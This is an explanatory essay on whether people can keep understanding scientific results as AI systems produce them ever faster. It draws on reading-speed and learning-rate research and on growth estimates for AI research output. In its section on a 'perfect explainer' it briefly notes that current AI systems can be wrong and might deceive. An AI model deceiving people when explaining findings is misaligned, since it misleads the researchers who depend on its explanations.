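# Human learning speed and the pace of machine knowledge production

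## What is the argument that people cannot keep up?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems have begun to carry out research as well as assist with it. They prove theorems, propose drugs and run analyses, and can do so in bulk. In October 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released a large set of new results in mathematics and theoretical computer science that one internal model had produced. Such results can be correct, and even useful, before any person understands them. Philosophers of science and working mathematicians now ask whether people can keep understanding scientific findings once machines produce many of them.

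The pessimistic argument, as stated in *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* (Heidari and Mohseni, 2026), is that if AI output grows faster than the human capacity to absorb it, the share of findings that people understand will fall.

1. Understanding a new result takes a person some minimum number of hours, which no explanation, however good, can remove.
2. Study time, meaning the hours that people have in a year for learning new results, grows slowly, because it depends on how many trained people there are and how long each can work.
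3. Machine output, meaning the number of new results that AI systems produce in a year, grows much faster, and keeps doing so.
4. Therefore the share of new results that at least one person understands falls year after year, even if a flawless AI stands ready to explain every one of them.

The argument would hold even if machines were no cleverer than people, as long as they produced enough easy results. It also doesn't imply that people will understand less than they do today, since the number of results they understand can rise every year while the share falls. The argument depends mostly on there being a minimum time needed to understand each result, which is a stronger claim than the familiar one that learning takes time. If better explanations halved the hours needed per result each time output doubled, the share would hold steady indefinitely.

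### Knowledge and understanding

A person can be told in a few seconds that a theorem is true, so the argument would be much weaker if it were only about knowledge. Its defenders therefore have to say what they mean by understanding, beyond knowing that something is true.

Heidari and Mohseni imagine an oracle that answers any question correctly but never explains its answers. If it supplied a vaccine, or a proof that a computer could check, people would be right to use it. They would have knowledge, because a reliable source is enough for that, but they would lack understanding, which requires each person to grasp the matter for themselves. Nobody could explain why the vaccine worked, or continue the research if the oracle went away.

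Jeremy Avigad's *Mathematical Understanding* (2026) shows the same gap inside mathematics with two proofs of a small theorem: if two whole numbers are each a sum of two squares, so is their product. The first proof uses high-school algebra. Multiplying a² + b² by c² + d² and rearranging gives (ac − bd)² + (ad + bc)². For example, 5 × 13 = 65 = 4² + 7². The proof is correct, but it leaves the reader with no idea where the formula came from. The second proof uses numbers of the form a + bi, where i is a square root of −1. Each has a "norm", a² + b², and the norm of a product equals the product of the norms. The theorem then follows in one line, and the reader learns an idea that is fundamental to number theory.

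Avigad quotes Henri Poincaré's observation that most people who have checked every step of a proof still want to know why the steps come in that order. He proposes that a theory of understanding should be a theory of abilities to think and reason. Heidari and Mohseni also describe understanding in terms of abilities. People should be able to explain a claim along with its assumptions and limits, challenge it and if necessary reject it, and keep the skills for such work without depending wholly on a particular AI system. The argument that people cannot keep up counts the hours it takes to acquire abilities like these.

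Heidari and Mohseni turn the contrast into a measure by distinguishing verified findings from understood ones. A *verified finding* is a claim that has passed a check the community accepts, such as an independent replication or formal verification, in which a computer checks a proof written in a language such as Lean. An *understood finding* is a verified finding that members of the community can also explain, defend and contest. Mathematicians often call the work of turning a verified finding into an understood one "digestion".

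In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős had posed in 1946 about how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Five mathematicians put the model's output into a form that people could evaluate, and then evaluated it (*Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity*, 2026). Less famous results may wait for this kind of review. In *Mathematics in the age of AI*, Terence Tao (2026) reports dozens of AI-generated proofs on websites that collect open problems. Several of the people who submitted proofs say they are not qualified to judge them, and a substantial number of the proofs remain unverified because no expert has volunteered to vouch for them.

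### Why assume a perfect explainer?

Today's AI systems explain things unevenly. Tao finds that they write with almost flawless grammar but spend too long on trivial points and too little on the most novel part of an argument. They can also be wrong, and might deceive. If the argument that people cannot keep up relied on these faults, it would fail once engineers fixed them.

The perfect explainer is an imagined AI that explains any result honestly, without error, at no cost and as clearly as possible. Heidari and Mohseni similarly assume an AI that is more accurate, less biased and more efficient than human researchers, but their assumption covers only competence and leaves open whether the AI shares human values. In *The Industrialization of Research*, Jeannot (2026) fears that people may come to need AI to explain scientific theories as well as to generate them. Imagining a perfect explainer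 means accepting that dependence for the sake of argument. Since error, deceit and bad writing are ruled out by assumption, only the time limit remains.

Bahar Taşkesen's *A Mathematical Theory of Understanding* (2026) offers a proof, within a simplified model of learning, that there is still a limit even with a teacher like that. A learner starts with some concepts and a set of rules, each of which makes a new concept learnable once certain others are in place. In one example, the learner begins with counting, which unlocks addition. Addition unlocks spatial arrays, and the two together unlock multiplication. This learner gets nothing from a lesson on multiplication that comes before arrays.

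The teacher in the model knows which concept the lessons are meant to reach, but still has to take the learner there along a valid route. For a fixed target, the length of the shortest such route sets a minimum teaching time, and any course with fewer lessons than that route has steps will fail. Once the course is long enough, suitable teaching is certain to succeed. Personal instruction can be faster than one course broadcast to everybody, by a factor that grows in proportion to the number of different kinds of learner. A perfect explainer would therefore be very valuable, but would still have to take learners through the necessary steps.

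This supports the claim that a minimum exists but doesn't show how large it is, since Taşkesen counts steps, not hours, and leaves out analogy, abstraction and forgetting. The model also keeps each learner's rules fixed, whereas many new concepts in the history of mathematics have provided shorter ways to reach old results.

Tao gives a more practical reason to doubt that smoother explanations always save time. In a proof written by a person, an apologetic remark or an unusually careful lemma marks a place where the author struggled and the reader should slow down. Polishing every step until all look equally easy makes the text "easy to read and hard to learn from". A perfect explainer would presumably keep the difficulties that help readers learn, and readers would still need time to work through them.

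### The share understood

A fraction makes the argument precise:

$$S = \min\left(1,\ \frac{N \times h}{R \times c}\right)$$

S is the share of a year's new results that at least one person understands. N is the number of people able to study such results, h is the hours each can spend on them in a year, R is the number of new results, and c is the hours one person needs to understand one result. The fraction divides the total hours available for study by the hours needed for every result to be understood once. S cannot exceed 1, because people cannot understand more results than there are.

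In an invented example, a field has 1,000 specialists who each have 500 hours a year, and a result takes 100 hours to understand, so together they can understand 5,000 results a year. If machines produce 5,000 results a year, the share that specialists can understand is 1. If output then doubles every year and nothing else changes, machines produce 40,000 results a year after three years, and the share falls to one eighth. A superb tutor who cuts the 100 hours to 25 would let the specialists understand 20,000 results a year, which raises the share to one half. Two more doublings of output return it to one eighth. A one-time improvement delays the decline, but only a change in one of the growth rates alters where the share is heading.

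In some respects, the fraction overestimates how well people can keep up. It assumes that no two specialists study the same result, that every specialist is equally able to study any result, and that no hours are spent on mistakes. Heidari and Mohseni want several members of a community to be able to question one another about each finding, which would multiply the hours needed per result. In another respect, the fraction underestimates people, because it treats results as unrelated. Forty theorems that rest on one new idea take less than forty times as long to study as the first.

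Each reply to the argument is a way to change one of these quantities. Better tutoring lowers c. So does compression, replacing many separate results with a simpler theory that covers them, which was David Hilbert's answer to the growth of mathematics long before computers. Layered summaries, in which an AI summarises its own summaries, also reduce reading time, but the reader may no longer understand the results. Triage, deciding which results get scarce human study and in what order, leaves R unchanged but limits the count to results worth studying. Explaining only the cruxes, the facts on which a decision depends, reduces both the number of results to study and the hours for each. Pacing lowers R itself. Training more specialists raises N, but only as fast as people can be trained. Dividing one result among several specialists doesn't reduce the total hours, but it lets them study a proof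 too long for any one of them.

### Older versions of the worry

People worried about the growth of science well before machines contributed to it. Derek de Solla Price remarked in *Little Science, Big Science ... and Beyond*, the enlarged 1986 edition of a 1963 book, that 80 to 90 percent of all the scientists who had ever lived were alive at the time of writing. *Regular Patterns in the Organization of Science* (Price, 1965) summarized measurements showing that the literature and manpower of science had both doubled every 10 to 15 years since Newton's time, growing by a factor of a little under a million. This growth could not last, because another hundredfold increase would require "two scientists for every man, woman, child, and dog in the population", as Price wrote in the 1963 book, quoted by Today in Science History.

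Price expected people and money to run short. In the figures, the number of readers grew along with the number of papers, so there was no reason for the ratio of study time to results to collapse. A paper also normally had at least one person who understood it, its author, so the share of results understood stayed close to 1 almost by definition. With machine output, results can multiply without any new scientists, and a proof can arrive with no human author who understands it. The limits Price foresaw on the number of scientists still limit the time available for study, but they no longer limit the number of results.

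The science fiction writer Ted Chiang (2000) imagined what human scientists would do if they could no longer keep up in "Catching crumbs from the table", a one-page story in *Nature*. The story is written as an editorial from a future in which nobody has submitted original research to the journal for 25 years. Genetically modified "metahumans" now do the science and share it by digital neural transfer, which ordinary brains cannot receive. Human scientists have turned to hermeneutics, the interpretation of texts. They decipher cryptic translations of metahuman papers and take metahuman devices apart to learn the physics behind them.

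The story often comes to mind in this debate, but its scientists face a different obstacle. They have enough time but cannot grasp the work. In terms of the fraction, c is infinite for the latest results, so extra hours would not help. Matthew Carter's essay *The Legibility Problem*, published by Asimov Press in 2026, does not separate the two obstacles. Carter fears both that AI systems will express their findings in concepts that do not map onto human ones and that they will produce more output than any human institution can parse, leaving discoveries unnoticed. Carter proposes a "translation layer" between AI science and human science, which addresses the first fear but not the second, because even a perfect explainer would not reduce the amount of output. Carter also mentions Steven Peck's short story "Démodé", which better isolates the time limit. In it, AI research produces eight million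 papers a day and university physicists idle away their careers.

### Three meanings of keeping up

How much the argument proves depends on what "keeping up" means.

Keeping up could mean that each person knows everything new. In that sense people clearly cannot keep up, but scientists have been unable to for generations. Price found that they instead work in clusters of about 100 authors, "invisible colleges" small enough for personal acquaintance, and follow the work of their own cluster. Machine output changes little here, though it puts knowing everything even further out of reach.

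Keeping up could mean that someone, somewhere, understands each result. The share of results that someone understands measures this. The argument has force here because human science used to meet this standard almost automatically. Heidari and Mohseni consider the objection that science has always lost understanding, since few physicists can derive the results their instruments rely on. They answer that the understanding usually passed to other people, such as toolmakers and other specialists, who could still be asked. An AI can take over a task without anyone keeping the understanding it displaces. Measured rates of learning and output are needed to tell whether the share is falling, and how fast.

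Keeping up could also mean understanding enough to decide well. To show that people cannot do this, the argument would need a further premise, that the results on which good decisions depend also multiply faster than people can study them. Medicine gives some reason to doubt this. Millions of people have taken the diabetes drug metformin, which Carter notes has been in use for over 70 years without a full account of how it works. Heidari and Mohseni cite lithium and general anaesthesia as similar cases. They accept such uses but still want there to be people who understand the science, partly because a check on an AI's reliability should not rest wholly on the AI. They concede that this reason would weigh less if people could verify that the AI shared their aims. Assuming a perfect explainer also removes part of this reason, since a decision-maker could ask it for whatever mattered and trust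 the answer. The assumption isolates the time limit, but it also makes that limit less dangerous for decisions than it would be with the AI systems people actually have.

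## How fast can a person take in knowledge?

The argument that people cannot keep up depends on how long a person takes to understand one new result. Psychologists and neuroscientists have measured several of the steps involved. Of these, reading is the fastest, memorizing is slower, and practicing a skill until one can do what was explained is slower still.

### Reading and listening

Adults read silently at an average of about 240 words a minute, according to a meta-analysis by the psychologist Marc Brysbaert that lowered the long-accepted figure of about 300. Brysbaert and Vantieghem (2023) recount this revision in *No Correlation Between Articulation Speed and Silent Reading Rate when Adults Read Short Texts*, where they also report their own experiment. Over video calls, they used a stopwatch to time 94 native Dutch speakers reading short texts about as hard as newspaper articles. The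 participants averaged 252 words a minute in silence and 160 aloud. The middle half of the silent readers fell between 204 and 276, but one person reached 878. Participants read in their normal way and signalled when they had finished, so the fastest may have skimmed.

The result also depends on the test. *The Myth of Normal Reading* cites average rates of about 212 words a minute on the Michigan Speed of Reading Test, 250 on the Nelson-Denny test and 300 on the Chapman-Cook test, in which readers mark the one word that doesn't fit in each short paragraph. People read differently when they skim for information than when they work through a physics textbook. The rate of 240 words a minute therefore applies to fairly easy prose that the reader doesn't have to study.

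Rayner, Schotter and colleagues (2016) reviewed the research in *So Much to Read, So Little Time* and concluded that readers are unlikely to double or triple a rate of 250 words a minute and still understand the text as well, despite the promises of speed-reading courses and apps. Some apps flash words one at a time in the centre of the screen so that readers don't have to move their eyes. But eye movements take up at most 10 percent of reading time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's summary of the review, *Speed Reading Promises Are Too Good to Be True, Scientists Find*. Readers who cannot go back to an earlier sentence also tend to understand less. Reading speed is limited mainly by the need to recognise words and work out how they combine. People who seem to read extremely fast usually know the subject already, which lets them skim for new points. Fast readers without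 that knowledge often remember little and cannot answer substantive questions about the text.

Listening has a similar limit. Kuperman, Kyröläinen and colleagues (2021), in *A Lingering Question Addressed*, gave the same people matched texts to read and to hear. Participants read at 269 words a minute on average. They followed speech at 270 words a minute without difficulty, but their comprehension dropped steeply at 315. Since reading and listening use different senses but reach nearly the same speed, the limit is probably how fast people can understand language.

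Even a perfect explainer, whether writing or speaking, could not deliver words much faster than an audiobook playing at 1.7 times normal speed. It could help the learner by choosing easier words and leaving out whatever the learner already knew.

### Ten bits a second

Words are an uneven unit, because a predictable word gives the reader less information than a surprising one. Information theory uses bits instead. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely, so 20 well-chosen questions can single out one item from about a million. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) uses bits to compare typing, video games, feats of memory and other tasks, and concludes that people process information at about 10 bits a second, although their senses take in about a billion bits a second.

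Their first example is an advanced typist who copies a manuscript at 120 words a minute, which is 2 words a second. A keyboard has dozens of keys, so each keystroke might seem to carry five or six bits. But English is so predictable that a character carries only about one bit on average. Typists rely on this predictability, and slow down sharply when they have to type random characters. At five characters to a word, the typist's rate is

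$$2\ \frac{\text{words}}{\text{second}} \times 5\ \frac{\text{characters}}{\text{word}} \times 1\ \frac{\text{bit}}{\text{character}} = 10\ \frac{\text{bits}}{\text{second}}$$

To test whether slow fingers explain this figure, Zheng and Meister looked at contests in which people take in information before acting on it. In blindfolded speedcubing, a contestant inspects a scrambled Rubik's cube, then puts on a blindfold and solves it from memory. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, so identifying one takes 65 bits. In a recent world record, the inspection lasted about 5.5 seconds, a rate of 11.8 bits a second. The order of a shuffled pack of cards amounts to about 226 bits, and a champion memorised a pack in 12.74 seconds, a rate of nearly 18 bits a second.

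| Activity | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Memorising binary digits for five minutes | 4.9 |
| Playing Tetris at a high rank | about 7 |
| Typing English | 10 |
| Playing StarCraft professionally | 10 |
| Inspecting a Rubik's cube before a blindfolded solve | 11.8 |
| Listening to English | about 13 |
| Memorising a pack of cards | 17.7 |
| Reading English | 28–45 |
| Recognising objects | 30–50 |
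| Speaking, across 17 languages | 39 |

Stories of photographic memory don't imply a much faster rate. Zheng and Meister consider an artist who paints whole cityscapes after a helicopter flight. Even if the artist had placed 1,000 buildings correctly, each in one of 1,000 styles, that would amount to only about 4 bits for each second of the 45-minute flight.

The highest rates in the table are for reading, speaking and recognising objects, and critics have pointed to the discrepancy. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) calls the figure of 10 bits a second contested and puts the serial stage of human thought, which handles one thing at a time, at tens of bits a second. Researchers disagree partly because they count different things. For speech, *What Needs to be Known in Order to Perform a Meaningful Scientific Comparison Between Animal Communications and Human Spoken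 Language* (2025) cites one estimate of about 39 bits a second, which counts information at the level of sounds, and another of about 13, at the level of words.

This disagreement hardly matters to someone trying to keep up with research, because the choice of method doesn't change how long it takes to hear a lecture. A method that gives three times as many bits per second of speech also gives about three times as many for the whole hour-long lecture.

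Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, raised a more basic objection in The New York Times (2024), that the estimate leaves out the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip, and that including them would give a vastly higher rate. But Sauerbrei found the argument "pretty airtight" for conscious tasks, which include studying a proof.

Elon Musk has said, roughly, that the implant company Neuralink exists to give people a high-bandwidth link to AI, because communicating through their fingers is too slow. Zheng and Meister predict that even with an implant, Musk's brain would exchange information with the computer at about 10 bits a second, so a telephone would do just as well. They locate the limit in the brain's central processing rather than in the eyes and fingers, which an implant could bypass. Central processing can follow only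 one line of thought at a time. Even chess grandmasters consider possible moves one after another, although considering them all at once would be a great advantage. Nobody has convincingly explained why a brain with billions of neurons to spare works this way. Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, told Scientific American that neural engineering may never bypass this speed limit.

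Matt Angle works at Paradromics, a brain implant company with a commercial interest in the question. In *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, Angle puts the rate at 10 to 50 bits a second and accepts that, at such rates, extra sensory input is unlikely to speed up thinking. Angle defends implants mainly as a way to restore the experience of seeing and moving, and adds that a device may have to record the brain in great detail to extract even a few useful bits, much as a speed camera needs a sharp picture to read a short number plate.

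Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, is slightly more hopeful, because the existing estimates all come from people using their natural bodies and so cannot rule out a faster stream of thought that never reaches the mouth or hands. Even so, Jiang expects diminishing returns from adding electrodes, because a person still has to form, select and confirm each thought. Jiang also doubts that anyone could upload a skill such as playing the piano, which depends on how a particular brain works with a particular pair of hands. Jiang sets aside the question of whether an implant could write purely factual knowledge into a brain. Such an implant would weaken the argument that people cannot keep up, but only if it supplied the ability to reason with a result as well as the memory of it.

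### How much people retain

Zheng and Meister calculate that a person who took in 10 bits a second, day and night, for 100 years would accumulate a little under 4 gigabytes. From the number of connections between neurons, they estimate that the brain can hold at most about 50 terabytes, more than 10,000 times as much. People therefore don't run out of room for new knowledge.

People seem to retain far less than 4 gigabytes. In 1986 the psychologist Thomas Landauer estimated that human memory holds about a billion bits, or 125 megabytes. He worked backwards from people's performance on memory tasks (Mollica and Piantadosi, 2019, *Humans store about 1.5 megabytes of information during language acquisition*). In one calculation, he estimated how many bits people would need to store per picture to recognise pictures they had seen before as accurately as they do. Several methods gave the same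 order of magnitude. If a person built up a billion bits over 70 years of 16-hour days, the average would be less than one bit per waking second. Landauer's methods drew a detailed critique, to which he replied, and the figure is at best rough.

Mollica and Piantadosi made a similar estimate for knowledge of English alone. They asked how many bits it would take to single out what an adult speaker knows from everything a child might have had to learn instead. Their best guess is 12.5 million bits, or about 1.5 megabytes. Word meanings account for 12 million of these, assuming 40,000 words and idioms at 300 bits each, and grammar accounts for fewer than 1,000. The total is very uncertain, with lower and upper bounds of 0.8 million and 41 million bits.

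Their best guess comes to nearly 2,000 bits a day for 18 years. At 10 bits a second, a child would take in 2,000 bits in a little over three minutes, and children spend much longer than that each day listening to people talk. The comparison is loose, because children learn much else from what they hear and have to infer how a language works from examples that never state it. But it suggests that slow intake isn't the main limit on learning.

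The same arithmetic greatly underestimates how long it takes to learn a technical concept. If the meaning of a word holds 300 bits, a person could take it in within half a minute, but a mathematics student who meets the word "manifold" for the first time needs far longer before they can reason about manifolds. One explanation, from Taşkesen's model of learning, is that a learner cannot use a lesson until they have the concepts that come before it. Another is that people need practice.

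### How much practice a skill takes

Educational software records each attempt that a student makes at an exercise, so researchers can see how much practice people need. For a 2023 paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, Kenneth Koedinger and colleagues analysed 27 such datasets, with 1.3 million attempts by nearly 7,000 students. The exercises covered mathematics, science, language and computer science, from elementary school to college. Lee, Klotz and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Regularity of Student Learning Rate*, set out the model that Koedinger's team used, which in simplified form is

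$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = a + bT$$

Here p is the probability that a student answers correctly on the first try, and T is the number of earlier attempts at exercises that use the same skill. The starting level is a, and the learning rate b is the improvement with each attempt. Both a and b vary by student and by skill.

A typical student began with about 65 percent accuracy and needed about 7 attempts to reach 80 percent. Students started from very different levels. Those at the 25th percentile of initial knowledge needed about 13 attempts to reach 80 percent, whereas those at the 75th needed about 4. They differed much less in how fast they improved. Students at the 25th percentile of learning rate needed about 8 attempts, and those at the 75th needed about 7. Koedinger's team called this an "astonishing regularity". If the team is right, people who seem to learn quickly have mostly met some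 of the material before.

Simpson, Norberg and Fancsali, in *Replicating an "Astonishing Regularity in Student Learning Rate"*, also found strong support for the regularity in a sample of more than 15,000 students. *Mathematics Matters or Maybe Not* draws on more than 612,000 student interactions with an online college chemistry course. The students' initial knowledge varied greatly, but they learned at nearly the same rate whatever their preparation in mathematics.

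How similar students' learning rates appear depends partly on how researchers select the data. Lee and colleagues fitted the same model to 26 of the original datasets, but counted only each student's first ten attempts at each skill. The estimated spread in learning rates rose by a median of 118 percent, while the spread in initial knowledge stayed about the same. Many programs move students on as soon as they master a skill, so the fastest learners leave the shortest records. Learning curves also tend to flatten with practice, so a straight line fitted to a long record can hide a fast start.

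Skycak objects in *Critique of Paper* that the learning rate leaves out what students learn from the lesson before the exercises begin. The model could give the same learning rate to a student who learns a great deal from the lesson and needs little practice as to one who learns almost nothing from it and needs a lot. The objection matters for a perfect explainer, which might help mainly by giving a much better first lesson.

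These criticisms leave open how much people differ in learning speed, but they don't suggest that many people can learn a skill without practice. Even students who started with an advantage needed several attempts to become fairly reliable at a skill. Reaching 80 percent accuracy on a school exercise is also a lower standard than defending a new proof against an expert's questions. Research-level skills probably take more practice than the ones in these datasets, unless better tutoring reduces the number of attempts.

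People also remember material better when they spread their study over several days than when they cram the same number of hours into one. Psychologists call this the spacing effect, and Hermann Ebbinghaus observed it in experiments on his own memory in the 1880s. Spacing need not reduce the number of results a specialist learns in a year, because the specialist can study other results in the gaps, but it does delay learning each one. If hundreds of results arrive in the same week, specialists who work double hours that week will probably remember less than twice as much a few months later.

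### A 60-page paper

A 60-page technical paper with 500 words to a page has 30,000 words. At 240 words a minute, a person could read it in 125 minutes. Someone with 500 hours of study time a year, like the specialists in the earlier example, could read 240 papers of this length in a year.

Few people would understand a difficult proof after reading it once at the speed of a newspaper article. Suppose a paper's proof uses 40 techniques that are new to the reader, learning each one takes seven attempts, and each attempt takes 20 minutes. Seven is the typical number from Koedinger's student data, and the other figures are invented. The reader needs about 93 hours of practice on top of 2 hours of reading, and can study only five such papers a year. A reader who already knew 30 of the techniques would need about 23 hours of practice and could study about 20 papers a year.

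| New techniques to learn | Hours of reading | Hours of practice | Papers in 500 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 0 | 240 |
| 10 | 2 | 23 | 20 |
| 40 | 2 | 93 | 5 |

Even if the reader who has 40 techniques to learn gave up all other work and studied for 2,000 hours a year, they could study only 21 papers in that time. Reading twice as fast would help even less, saving about one hour in 95.

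The best-established limits therefore account for only a small part of the time. People cannot follow several lines of thought at once, and their comprehension drops when language arrives much faster than 270 words a minute. No training or device has removed either limit, so a text of this length takes a minimum of roughly two hours. Even a perfect explainer could reduce that minimum only by shortening the text. Any further time depends mostly on what the reader already knows and how much practice each new technique takes. Both can change, so the 95 hours in the example is not a fixed minimum.

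Prior knowledge also takes time to acquire. By the same assumptions, the reader who already knew 30 of the techniques once spent 70 hours learning them. Knowing them saves time whenever another paper uses them.

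## How much faster is machine output growing than the number of experts?

Whether people can keep up with machine-produced results depends both on how many hours a person needs to understand one and on whether the number of people able to study them grows as fast as the number of results. UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education and science, counts the world's researchers, but nobody counts machine-produced results. Estimates of machine output therefore start from the growth of computing power and must then account for how much of that power produces new knowledge.

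### The supply of researchers

The world had the equivalent of about 8.9 million full-time researchers in 2018, according to the 2021 *UNESCO Science Report*. The total had grown by 13.7 percent in four years, or about 3.3 percent a year. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse similarly put the growth of human research effort at under 5 percent a year. Their chart uses 4 percent, a rate at which the number of researchers would double in about 18 years.

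Very few of these researchers could study any particular result. UNESCO uses the definition of a researcher in the *Frascati Manual*, the OECD's guide to research statistics. The definition covers any professional who creates new knowledge, including battery engineers and number theorists, who could not quickly check each other's work. For a specialised proof, a few dozen people may be able to study it.

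Training more experts takes years. A doctorate usually takes four to seven years after a first degree, so most students who start now will finish in the early 2030s. If machine output quadrupled every year, it would be about 1,000 times larger after five years.

Training also tends to get longer. The economist Benjamin Jones argued in *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"* (2009) that as knowledge accumulates, each generation of inventors has more to learn before it can add anything. People respond by studying for longer, specialising more narrowly and working in larger teams. In US patent records, Jones found that inventors' age at their first invention rose by about 0.6 years a decade.

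Each decade, training lengthens by 0.6 years, or less than 2 percent of a 35-year career. This loss is small compared with growth in the number of researchers, which is about 4 percent every year. Narrower specialisation probably matters more, because it leaves fewer people who can study a given result without first learning another field. Jones's records also come from a time when knowledge grew only as fast as people could produce it. If researchers had to learn machine-made results before doing anything else, the amount they have to learn could grow much faster. But someone who only has to understand results might need less training than someone who has to discover them.

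### Where the 25-fold estimate comes from

MacAskill and Moorhouse measure "AI research effort" by how many remote human researchers it would take to contribute as much. On the trends of early 2025, they calculate that once AI effort matches human effort, it would go on growing at least 25-fold a year. The calculation multiplies two yearly growth rates:

$$\underbrace{10}_{\text{efficiency}} \times \underbrace{2.5}_{\text{hardware}} = 25$$

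The hardware figure is the growth in computing power available for inference, which means running models that are already trained. With 2.5 times as much computing power, companies can run 2.5 times as many copies of the same model.

The efficiency figure comes from prices. In late 2022 OpenAI charged $20 per million tokens (words or pieces of words) for its model GPT-3.5. MacAskill and Moorhouse report that by early 2025 a faster model that scored better on a broad test of knowledge cost about $0.04 per million, a 500-fold drop. That is about 8-fold a year if the drop took three years and 22-fold if it took two, and they use 10-fold.

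They support this figure with trends in training. The computing power used in the largest training runs had grown about 4.5-fold a year since 2010, and better algorithms cut the computing needed to train a model of given ability about 3-fold a year. Together, these make "effective" training computing grow more than 10-fold a year. As a very rough rule, doubling effective training computing halves the cost of running a model at an established level of ability. The training trends are thus a second way to reach the efficiency figure, so multiplying the 25 by them would count the same progress twice.

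MacAskill and Moorhouse think 25 is probably too low. They leave out improvements that developers make after the main training run, such as better use of tools. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, informally estimated that these improvements contribute another 3-fold a year, which would raise the figure to 75. They also assume that developers use all progress to run more copies, when developers could run fewer, smarter ones. The inputs are uncertain, however. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite a 90 percent confidence interval of 1.5-fold to 11.8-fold a year for the growth of computing used in training between 2022 and 2024.

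Growth this fast can go unnoticed at first. Suppose AI systems contribute 1 unit of research effort in a year when people contribute 100. If AI effort then grows 25-fold a year and human effort grows 4 percent, the total rises from 101 to 129 after one year, which people might mistake for a good year of ordinary scientific progress. The total reaches about 733 after two years and 15,700 after three.

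### What the figures from 2026 change

*Trends in AI*, which the research group Epoch AI updated in November 2026, estimates that the computing power used to train AI models has grown 5-fold a year since 2020. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly 6-fold in 2023.

The largest revision concerns prices. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) found that the lowest cost of reaching a given score fell about 13-fold a year across five tests of mathematics, science and games. In January 2025, for example, a model that scored 75 percent on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, another model did as well for 0.04 cents a question. Costs fell 16-fold to 19-fold a year in mathematics and 7-fold to 10-fold in games. They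 fell fastest just after a model first reached a score, at 75-fold a year, and the rate slowed to 4.7-fold two years later.

AI work grows about 22-fold a year if the 13-fold annual fall in prices is adjusted for cheaper chips and then multiplied by the 2.5-fold growth in hardware. Without the adjustment, the result would be about 33-fold, but cheaper chips would count twice, because they lower prices and also add to hardware growth. By Epoch AI's measure, a dollar buys about 1.49 times as much computing power each year, so dividing 13 by 1.49 leaves an efficiency gain of about 8.7-fold.

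Competition lowers prices too. Roodman and Bye suggest that a company can charge extra for a new level of performance until rivals reach it, so some of the fall in price may come from thinner profit margins. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach and colleagues (2025) tried to remove the effects of both competition and cheaper hardware. They looked only at models that anyone can download and run, and subtracted the fall in hardware prices. That left a gain of about 3-fold a year from better algorithms, an estimate quoted in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum post revised in February 2026. Estimates also depend heavily on the test used. In earlier work that Gundlach and colleagues review, one team found that the cost of solving problems fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics benchmark and 3.23-fold on another.

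| Basis for the efficiency gain | Efficiency, per year | Hardware, per year | AI work, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| MacAskill and Moorhouse, early 2025 | 10× | 2.5× | 25× |
| Roodman and Bye's price fall, without cheaper chips | 8.7× | 2.5× | 22× |
| Better algorithms alone | 3× | 2.5× | 7.5× |

The hardware figure may be somewhat low. It describes new chips, but AI systems run on all the chips in service. Emberson finds in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that the total computing power of these chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, growth in the total will slow towards the same rate. Raw computing power also understates what newer chips can do, because memory and the links between chips limit how many AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) a chip can run. Li takes these limits into account in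 *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* and finds that capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year when computing power grew 2.6-fold.

On these figures, the amount of AI work grows 7-fold to 30-fold a year. Even at the low end, that is growth of 600 percent, more than 100 times the growth rate of the research workforce.

AI systems could also outnumber researchers soon. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) estimates that chips made from 2025 through 2027 could run enough top-tier agents to match the weekly hours of 140 million to 700 million full-time workers. That is 16 to 79 times the number of researchers UNESCO counted in 2018. Comparing hours probably overstates how much work the agents could do, though. In November 2026, Epoch AI's staff tried six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on real tasks from their own work, and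 none met their standard for an employee (Epoch AI, *Our latest work*).

Most of these agents will presumably do something other than research. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (Sevilla, 2026) finds that demand for AI text and code seems to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce it, so research has to compete with paying customers for that capacity. Research seems to be getting a larger share of it at AI companies. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* includes an estimate that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at customer prices, was recently doubling about every month. No company can sustain that growth for long, but while it lasts, AI effort in research grows faster than the hardware.

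### Three projections

The fraction from the start of the argument turns these growth rates into a forecast. Suppose that people understand every new result today, that the number of researchers grows 4 percent a year, and that both the study hours per person and the hours needed per result stay the same. If output grows by a factor of g each year, the share understood after t years is

$$S_t = \left(\frac{1.04}{g}\right)^t$$

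| Growth of output per year | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5× | 69% | 48% | 33% |
| 4× | 26% | 6.8% | 1.8% |
| 25× | 4.2% | 0.17% | 0.007% |

Output would grow 25-fold only if results rose in proportion to the highest estimate of AI effort above. The hardware alone would allow about 4-fold growth if AI systems became no more efficient. Growth of 1.5-fold would mean that slow experiments or other obstacles keep most of the extra effort from producing results.

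In a field that starts with 10,000 results a year, people would understand about 11,250 results in the third year under any of these assumptions, more than in any earlier year. By then the field would be producing 33,750 results a year in the slowest case, 640,000 in the middle one and 156 million in the fastest.

Recruiting more researchers makes little difference. If their number grew 8 percent a year instead of 4, the share after three years of 4-fold annual growth in machine output would be 2.0 percent instead of 1.8.

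### Does more computing mean more knowledge?

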